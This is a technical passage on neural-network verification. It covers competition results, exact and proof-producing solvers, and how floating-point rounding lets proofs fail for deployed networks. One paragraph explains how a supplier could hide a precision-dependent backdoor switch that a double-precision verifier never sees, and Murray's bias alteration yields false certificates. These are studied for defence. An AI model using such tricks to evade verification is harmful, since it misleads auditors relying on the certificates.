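PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition. It solved 2,679 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, and the organisers marked none of its answers as incorrect. It also solved all 186 instances of ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. However, its team chose a machine with a GPU, so these results may not reflect the sound mode. PyRAT also came third in 2025, on a machine without a GPU (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks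 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Its code is closed, which makes it harder for an outside auditor to rely on.

### SMT solvers that compute with fractions

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a formula that joins inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" has a solution. General-purpose solvers such as Z3 do linear arithmetic with fractions, so rounding errors don't affect their verdicts.

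The encoding is also simpler than a mixed integer program. For the first neuron of the two-neuron network, it is

(x ≥ 0 and z₁ = x) or (x < 0 and z₁ = 0).

This formula contains no limits on the neuron's input, so a wrong limit cannot exclude a counterexample. SMT solvers also accept strict inequalities such as y > 5 and can directly express "at least one rival label scores as high". The competition's original property format, VNN-LIB 1.0, is a subset of the standard SMT input language, so the user mainly has to add the network's equations.

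This solver is slower because it uses fractions at every step, including the many steps where floating-point arithmetic would have been enough. Without limits, it also can't narrow down a neuron's output much until it has fixed the neuron's phase, so it may have to try far more combinations. Adding valid limits and the triangle relaxation would help, but would bring back the risk of a wrong limit. When the solver fails, it usually times out rather than returning a false verdict.

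None of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition used a general SMT solver of this kind as its main engine. One of them, SobolBox, uses Z3 to compare the property with ranges for the network's outputs, but it estimates those ranges by sampling and optimisation without proving them, so Z3's exact arithmetic does not make the verdict sound. Its developer describes the certificates as "high-confidence but unsound".

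An SMT-style search can also rely on inexact arithmetic. NeuralSAT, for example, uses such a search but solves its linear programs with Gurobi, a floating-point solver. An SMT solver that uses rational arithmetic is probably most useful for very small networks, or as an independent check on the encoding and limits of a larger method.

### Verifiers that produce proofs

Marabou combines a simplex solver with case splits on the neurons' phases. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how it can also write a proof of its result. For each variable, Marabou stores the multipliers that justify the variable's current limits. If the search finds no counterexample, Marabou writes out the tree of case splits with a Farkas certificate for every leaf, and a separate program checks this proof.

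In the 2022 evaluation, checking failed for only 77 leaves. For these, the stored multipliers did not lead to a contradiction, probably because of numerical instability. A single failed leaf leaves a property unproven, but without the check, the user would not have known about the failure.

The first checker was a C++ program. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a version written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, that computes with arbitrary precision. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents its successor, Imarabou. Imarabou has a formally verified core, with a machine-checked proof that it applies the Farkas lemma correctly, but users still have to trust the code outside the core.

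*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that when a verifier produces a proof, the verdict depends on the checker instead of the verifier, and that different implementations of the checker can trade precision for speed. A fast checker is useful during development, but the final check should use exact arithmetic.

Proofs can be large because every leaf needs its own certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces their size by removing derived facts that no later step uses and then looking for a minimal subset of the rest. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a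 smaller network and proving that this network covers everything the original can do.

*PICID* (2025) uses the proofs to speed up the search by learning from each contradiction which combinations of phases to avoid. It solved more queries than Marabou in most cases, and both solving and checking usually took less time. Carcara, an independent checker, tested its proofs on four benchmarks. On three of them, every proof that Carcara finished checking was correct, except for one numerically unstable ACAS Xu query.

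PICID's results also show that producing detailed proofs slows down solving. NeuralSAT, which can produce proofs too, solved more queries than PICID and was faster on average. But PICID produced proofs for more of the properties that hold, and its proofs took much less time to check. Tsao and Talbot's test suggests a similar limit for Marabou, which found six counterexamples but proved none of the true properties within five minutes.

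As with an exact solver's log, someone still has to check the translation of the network.

### What the competition's rules can reveal

A tool's record in VNN-COMP is useful evidence, but the scoring cannot detect every false certification. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that reports a violation to supply an input that breaks the property. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers ignore any output values the tool supplies and run the input through the network themselves, using ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks.

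The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input, but Ladner and colleagues describe a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the outputs. If the output constraints hold exactly in the reference run, the counterexample is valid and any tool that certified the property loses points. If they hold only within the tolerance, the tool that reported the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that certified the property are not penalized. For example, if a counterexample needs a margin of at most 0 and the reference run gives 0.00005, the tool that found the input and a tool that certified the property can both score, although their verdicts contradict each other.

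The organisers also fixed the software versions and ran the reference network on a CPU, which makes the scoring reproducible. They acknowledge that the reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one system and invalid on another.

A tool loses points for a false certification only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If none does, every tool that certified the property gets credit. Two benchmarks make such errors easier to expose. SAT ReLU has known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find. On SoundnessBench, the organisers marked eight of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's as incorrect.

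The totals need careful reading because they also include missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, a new tool, had 955 incorrect results, and its developer reports that a late bug had corrupted its counterexamples. Such errors are easy to detect. The organisers plan to look into using known answers as the ground truth, and in the longer term they aim to require proofs from tools that certify a property.

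### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the size of the network, the margin, who supplied the weights and who has to be convinced. The following procedure starts with the tests that need the least computation.

1. **Search for counterexamples.** Run an attack algorithm and a fast verifier. Replay every counterexample, from this or any later step, on the deployed network, with the same hardware, number format and software that will be in use.
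   - If the deployed network breaks the property, the property is false and no proof is needed.
   - If it does not, evaluate the input in fractions. An exact violation means that the property is false for the real-arithmetic network, so the user has to change the network or weaken the claim, for example by reducing the radius.
   - If there is no violation in fractions either, the counterexample came from a numerical error. Discard it and continue the search.

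2. **Consider who supplied the weights.** If the supplier benefits from a favourable verdict, do not rely on a safety margin or on agreement between floating-point verifiers. Use a method that controls or checks the rounding.

3. **Consider who has to be convinced.** A team that trained the network itself can use a safety margin to compare versions during development, provided it treats the result as a test. For a final internal decision, a verifier with directed rounding may be enough. A customer or regulator should receive a proof file that they can check themselves, along with the translation of the network.

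4. **Choose by size and margin.** The fast verifier's lower bound gives a first indication of the margin. The size limits below are rough estimates.

| Network | Clearly positive margin | Margin close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| About five inputs and a few hundred neurons | PyRAT on a CPU, or Marabou or PICID if others need a proof | Marabou or PICID, with an exact solver for any leaf that fails |
| More inputs, but at most a few hundred unstable neurons | Fast verifier, then a check of each leaf in fractions | Exact MILP solver with a proof log |
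| Thousands of unstable neurons | Bound propagation with outward rounding, with few or no splits | Probably no affordable proof |

5. **Handle whatever remains open.** Tighten the limits or divide the input region, and use the exact solver only on the parts that the cheaper method could not close. If some parts are still open when time runs out, the verdict is "unknown". The user can then certify a smaller region, or retrain the network so that fewer neurons are unstable.

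## Extending the proof to the network as it runs

Every method so far, whether exact or less computationally demanding, proves a property of the network as computed in real-number arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so a correctly proved property may not hold for the program that runs.

### A correct proof that fails in practice

Consider a network with one input x between 3/4 and 1 and the output

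y = 1 − (ReLU(2⁵⁴ + x) − 2⁵⁴).

The claim is that y is always below 1/2. In real arithmetic, the neuron outputs 2⁵⁴ + x, and subtracting 2⁵⁴ leaves x. Then y = 1 − x, which is at most 1/4. The neuron is always active, so the program needs no binary variable. The proof takes one step. If y were at least 1/2, x would be at most 1/2, which contradicts x ≥ 3/4. An exact solver would certify the claim, and a checker would accept its log.

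In double precision, the next representable number after 2⁵⁴ is 2⁵⁴ + 4, so 2⁵⁴ + x rounds to 2⁵⁴ for every permitted x. Subtracting 2⁵⁴ then gives 0, and y is 1. The deployed network therefore violates the claim on every permitted input. The same happens in the 32-bit format, which has fewer digits.

Exact solving would stop Zombori and colleagues' attack, but it cannot help here because the network itself does the rounding.

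### The order and precision of the arithmetic

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the real-arithmetic network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, even for verifiers based on interval arithmetic.

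Szasz (2025), a co-author of the paper, illustrates the reason in slides with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision. The exact answer is 2⁵³ + 2.

| Order of addition | Computed result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | only 2⁵³ + 2 |

Double-precision numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. The computed value of 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 therefore depends on the order of addition. A verifier that adds the ones first gets an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2. If the deployed network adds them to 2⁵³ one at a time, it returns 2⁵³, which lies outside that interval even though the verifier rounded outwards at every step.

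The interval would contain the network's result if both were computed with the same order of additions and the same number format, because rounding to nearest never gives less than rounding down or more than rounding up. But the user often does not know the order. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX, a common file format for networks, does not specify it. On some hardware the order can change between runs. There are too many orders to try them all, since just ten numbers can be added in pairs in more than 34 million ways.

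An attacker can exploit the difference between the verifier's arithmetic and that of the running network. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in double precision. A supplier could use this expression as a switch that activates a backdoor only in the 32-bit format. A verifier that computes in double precision or in fractions always gets 1, so it analyses the network with the backdoor off. A similar sum can detect the order of additions, which may differ between a CPU and a GPU. Searching for counterexamples on the verifier's own machine would not help either, because the backdoor depends on the machine rather than the input.

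*No Soundness in the Real World* reports tests of several well-known verifiers on networks of this kind, and all of the verifiers were vulnerable. Szasz concludes that no existing verifier is sound for floating-point networks. Murray disagrees and lists several that are, including ERAN, which propagates bounds and accounts for the network's rounding. The disagreement seems to depend partly on how much a verifier may assume about the hardware. Murray assumes standard floating-point arithmetic and accepts that the guarantee does not cover runtimes that depart from it.

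### False certificates from a verified certifier

Murray also tested whether rounding can refute certificates for networks without such switches. The certificates came from a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in fractions. It calculates a Lipschitz constant L instead of searching for counterexamples. L limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves, and the certifier certifies an image if the margin there exceeds L·ε, where ε is the radius in Euclidean distance. The true change in the margin is usually much smaller than L·ε, which leaves some room for error, and Murray wanted to know whether it is enough to absorb the network's rounding.

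Murray searched close to the boundary between two labels and found 30 false certificates for each of three networks running in the 32-bit format, but their radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. Murray also searched for counterexamples among ordinary 8-bit images near each certified test image, using the radii Tobler and colleagues had used, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, and found none for any of the three networks.

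The result changed when Murray added a bias of 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and gave the output layer biases that cancel it. In real arithmetic this has almost no effect, and the Lipschitz constant does not depend on the biases. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. In the 32-bit format, however, neighbouring numbers close to 10⁶ are 1/16 apart, so each neuron's output loses most of its useful digits. The error in the network's scores grew by a factor of about a million.

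For 24 of the 9,549 certified images, Murray found another image within the radius of 0.3 that the running network labels differently. The same alteration produced 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for one that classifies colour photographs. These are minimum counts because the search may have missed some. The alteration lowered the digit network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it.

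An exact MILP verifier is less protected against rounding error than this certifier, because it finds the true minimum margin and so also certifies images whose margin is barely above zero.

### Adding rounding errors to the program

The remedy is to make the MILP describe the numbers that the deployed network computes. For a neuron with n inputs, the equation for its input s becomes

s = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b + e.

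Here s and the zᵢ are computed values, and the new variable e is the total rounding error in the sum.

The standard analysis of rounding gives a limit on e. The computer rounds each product once when it multiplies and at most n more times as it adds the other products and the bias. Each rounding changes the value by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is the unit roundoff. It follows that

|e| ≤ γ·(|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ| + |b|), where γ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

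As Murray notes, a bound of this kind holds for any order of addition, so the user does not need to know the order. For 784 inputs, γ is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ in the 32-bit format and 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ in double precision.

The bound is easy to write as linear constraints. ReLU outputs are never negative, and neither are pixel values, so |wᵢzᵢ| equals |wᵢ|zᵢ. The program therefore needs two inequalities for each neuron:

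- e ≤ γ·(|w₁|z₁ + … + |wₙ|zₙ + |b|)
- e ≥ −γ·(|w₁|z₁ + … + |wₙ|zₙ + |b|)

If a network input can be negative, the user can replace its absolute value with the largest one in the permitted region.

The ReLU involves no rounding, so the big-M constraints keep their form. But the interval from l to u must now contain every value of s that the deployed network can compute. When calculating these limits by interval arithmetic, the user adds the largest possible error to each upper limit and subtracts it from each lower limit before moving to the next layer. The wider limits may make a barely stable neuron unstable, so that it needs a binary variable. The only other addition is one continuous variable per neuron.

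The method is sound because every run of the deployed network satisfies the constraints that describe the network. Each variable in the program takes the value the network computed, and each e is the actual error. If adding the negated property makes the program infeasible, no run can violate the property.

The solver can report a counterexample even when the deployed network satisfies the property, because it can choose errors that no actual computation produces. The method is therefore sound but no longer complete, and the user has to replay any reported counterexample on the deployed network.

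In the example with 2⁵⁴, the neuron's weight is 1, so multiplying causes no error and only the addition rounds. The error is at most u·(2⁵⁴ + 1), which is about 2. With an error of −2 and x = 3/4, the program allows y to reach about 2.25, so the solver cannot certify that y stays below 1/2. The deployed network never outputs 2.25, but it does output 1, which corresponds to e = −x, so the property is false and a certificate would be wrong.

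Rounding hardly affects the two-neuron network from earlier sections. Its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1/4) for x between −1 and 1, and the claim is that this stays below 1/8. In the 32-bit format, the addition x + 1/4 has an error of at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, and so does the final subtraction. When the first neuron is active, the upper bound on the output rises from −0.25 to about −0.24999985. When it is inactive, the bound rises from 0 to less than 10⁻⁷. Both bounds are still far below 1/8, so the claim also holds for the deployed network.

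The method can fail to prove a true claim. For example, the output of the deployed network never exceeds 0, because rounding cannot make x + 1/4 smaller than x. But the solver cannot prove this stricter claim, because the error variable for the final subtraction allows a tiny positive output.

Floating-point solvers are poorly suited to programs with such small errors. For a neuron with 784 inputs in double precision, the coefficients γ|wᵢ| are below 10⁻¹³ for most weights. Gurobi treats matrix entries that small as zero, which would delete the error terms from the program. An exact solver keeps them. The user can shorten the solver's fractions by rounding γ up, for example to 1/20,000 for 784 inputs in the 32-bit format.

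Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a related method and a tool, FMIPVerify, in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. They replace the floating-point operations with intervals of real numbers that cover the rounding, then encode the resulting network as a MILP. They report that FMIPVerify verifies the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than complete verifiers such as MIPVerify. They describe their MILP formulations as exact, but ruling out the solver errors described earlier still requires an exact solver or checks on a floating-point one. According to Murray, the experiments used images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's own.

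### When the error bound holds

The bound on e depends on several conditions, which the user should check for the actual software and hardware.

- Overflow must not occur. In the 32-bit format, a result larger than about 3.4 × 10³⁸ becomes infinite and the bound no longer applies. It is enough to show that the sum of the absolute values of the products and the bias, multiplied by 1 + γ, always stays below this limit. The limits on the neurons supply the numbers for this test.
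- The bound must allow for underflow. A product extremely close to zero loses digits, so its relative error can be large. Under the standard rules, adding 2⁻¹⁵⁰ per product to the bound covers this in the 32-bit format, apart from a negligible factor of 1 + γ. For 784 products the addition is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴³. Some software replaces such tiny results with zero, which requires a larger constant. Murray found that TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, does this in the 32-bit format.
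- The software must multiply each weight by its input and add the products. Fast convolution methods such as Winograd's combine several inputs before multiplying, so they need a separate error analysis. Accelerators that use fewer digits inside a calculation also need one.
- The computer must round to nearest. For other rounding modes, Murray doubles both u and the constant for underflow.
- The permitted region must contain the inputs as the network receives them, after rounding. Widening each end of a pixel's range to the next representable number covers this.
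- The deployed network must use the weights in the proof. Software that converts them to a shorter format or merges layers before running the network changes the function.

Any other operation that rounds needs its own error variable. Batch normalisation is one example, unless the user has merged it into the neighbouring weights.

### How many certificates survive

An alternative is to leave the exact proof unchanged and bound the network's total rounding error separately. If every score the deployed network computes in the region is within D of its real-arithmetic value, the margin can change by at most 2D. The exact solver then has to prove that the real-arithmetic margin is above 2D throughout the region. One proof covers every machine whose error is at most D.

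This requires a valid bound D. Murray calculates the error layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most α times the error before it, plus β, where α is roughly the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector and β covers the rounding within the layer. Murray's certifier then requires the image's margin to exceed L·ε plus the possible errors at the image and at any other input within the radius.

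The bound D is usually looser than the bound from a MILP with error variables, because D combines the worst case of every layer. The MILP tracks each error through the network, so it accounts for partial cancellation when an error reaches the output along several paths. The errors may still not be negligible. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights of average size 0.05, the error bound in the 32-bit format can reach about 0.0018, and later layers may amplify the error.

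Murray compared the new certifier with ERAN on five image classifiers with eight to twelve hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and the tool certifies. For the lenient ERAN column, Murray modified ERAN to undercount the 32-bit rounding errors, to give it an advantage.

| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, real arithmetic | ERAN, 32-bit lenient | ERAN, 32-bit as released |
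|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The released version of ERAN certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. Murray explains that ERAN adds a rounding error for every product in its analysis and that these errors compound as the network gets deeper and wider. Murray's certifier adds a single error to each margin. The two tools also used different distance measures, with ERAN certifying a smaller region around each image, so each tool's own losses are more informative than the differences between the tools.

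Murray's 32-bit figures rely on an additional run of the network in double precision, which the certifier uses to estimate the 32-bit error more closely, with a proven allowance for the double-precision run's own errors. Without this step, the figure for photographs falls from 27.52% to 16.96%. A machine-checked proof covers the mathematics behind the certifier but not its Python code.

Murray's certifier certified no images at the standard radii on the networks with altered biases, because the possible rounding error was larger than the margins. Many of the images it rejected may be robust.

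In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates to the network's rounding on the five classifiers. Where the hardware allows it, running the network in double precision may therefore be the simplest way to extend a proof to the network as it runs, although the user still has to calculate the error bound. In a 16-bit floating-point format, neither tool certified anything. FMIPVerify's results on small networks give little indication of how a MILP with error variables would perform on classifiers of this size.

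### Networks that compute with whole numbers

Many small processors have no floating-point hardware, so networks on them usually compute in fixed point. A fixed-point number is a whole number divided by a fixed power of two. With four fractional bits, for example, the processor stores 2.0625 as 33, because 33/16 = 2.0625. Adding whole numbers is exact unless the result overflows, so the order of the additions does not matter. The network rounds only at known places, and a MILP can describe this rounding exactly.

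Multiplying two numbers with four fractional bits gives a number with eight. To return to four, the processor divides by 2⁴ and rounds down. If η is the value after division by 2ᶠ and before rounding, Mistry and colleagues describe the rounded value with a whole-number variable ζ and the constraints

η − c ≤ ζ ≤ η,

where c is a constant below 1 and at least 1 − 2⁻ᶠ.

Only one whole number satisfies both inequalities, and it is η rounded down. The fractional part of η is a multiple of 2⁻ᶠ below 1, so it is at most 1 − 2⁻ᶠ, and rounding down lowers η by no more than c. Any smaller whole number is at least 1 below η, which is too low, and any larger one is above η. For example, dividing 55 by 4 gives η = 13.75. With c = 0.75, ζ must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it is 13.

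The result may also be too large for the processor's number format. Mistry and colleagues model processors that replace such a value with the largest or smallest number they can store. Big-M constraints can express this replacement as a minimum and a maximum. Some processors instead let the value wrap around from one end of the range to the other, which is much harder to encode in a MILP.

Mistry and colleagues give an example in which a property holds in real arithmetic and fails in fixed point without any extreme weights. The network computes

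y = 1 + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

with x₁ between 2.09375 and 3 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1. The property is that y is at least 2.09375. In real arithmetic this formula simplifies to y = 1 + x₁ − x₂, so the property holds. With four fractional bits, the processor has to store 2.09375 as 33.5 sixteenths, which it rounds down to 33. The smallest output is then 33/16 = 2.0625, and the property fails.

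Whole numbers also remove the difficulty with strict inequalities. The negation of this property is y < 2.09375, which a MILP cannot contain. But the stored output is a whole number of sixteenths, so the negation holds exactly when the stored output is at most 33.

Mistry and colleagues solved their programs with Gurobi, so solver errors remain possible. They recommend c = 1 − 2⁻²ᴮ for B-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, c is below 1 by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, much less than Gurobi's default constraint tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so when η is already a whole number, the solver could accept ζ = η − 1 and return a false counterexample. A smaller c within the permitted range reduces this risk, and an exact solver removes it. The fixed-point encoding should suit an exact solver fairly well, since most of its coefficients are whole numbers or short fractions, but every rounding step adds an integer variable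 that the solver may have to branch on.

With Gurobi, the method worked well on image classifiers. On 315 robustness problems about four digit classifiers with 8-bit numbers, it solved 290 using one processor thread and all 315 using eight. The largest of these classifiers had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and its program had 278,485 variables. A competing method, which used an SMT solver that works on individual bits, ran out of time or memory on every problem. Increasing the number of bits hardly affected the MILP's running time.

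On ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the SMT solver timed out on 5 of 180 questions, while the MILP method timed out on 40 with one thread and 20 with eight. Mistry and colleagues did not use range analysis to find stable neurons beforehand, and they expect it would make their method faster.

### Verifying the code itself

A floating-point network is also a computer program, so software verifiers can check it directly. They can model every rounding in the order the code performs it, so they do not need an error bound that allows for rounding errors that never occur.

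Manino and colleagues use the SoftSign activation function, x/(|x| + 1), to illustrate the precision this requires. In real arithmetic, its output never falls as x increases. In the 32-bit format, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A proof that assumes the function never decreases would therefore be wrong for the running code.

Researchers tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program had a property to check and a reference verdict. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the verifiers on average gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

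The tools' results varied widely. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones. Most incorrect verdicts were false alarms, except that PeSCo classified ten unsafe programs as safe.

Size is the main obstacle. On average, the verifiers correctly answered 42% of the questions about single layers, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. In the two categories taken from the neural network verification competition, the averages were 3% and 0%. Progress has also been uneven. On the same benchmark, the 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct and 10 incorrect verdicts, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct and no incorrect ones.

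While building the benchmark, Manino and colleagues also gathered some evidence of how often rounding changes a verdict. They converted competition networks into C and tested the counterexamples that other verifiers had found for 208 properties. A counterexample still worked in the C program for 206 of the properties. This fits Murray's finding that rounding rarely matters at practical radii for networks that nobody has manipulated. The test does not measure false certifications, however, because they had no independent way to check the properties that the other verifiers had certified.

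For now, software verification seems more useful for small parts of a network than for a whole classifier. A user could apply it to one layer at a time to confirm some of the conditions for the error bound, such as the absence of overflow. The result applies to the source code, so the compiler must not reorder or shorten the arithmetic.
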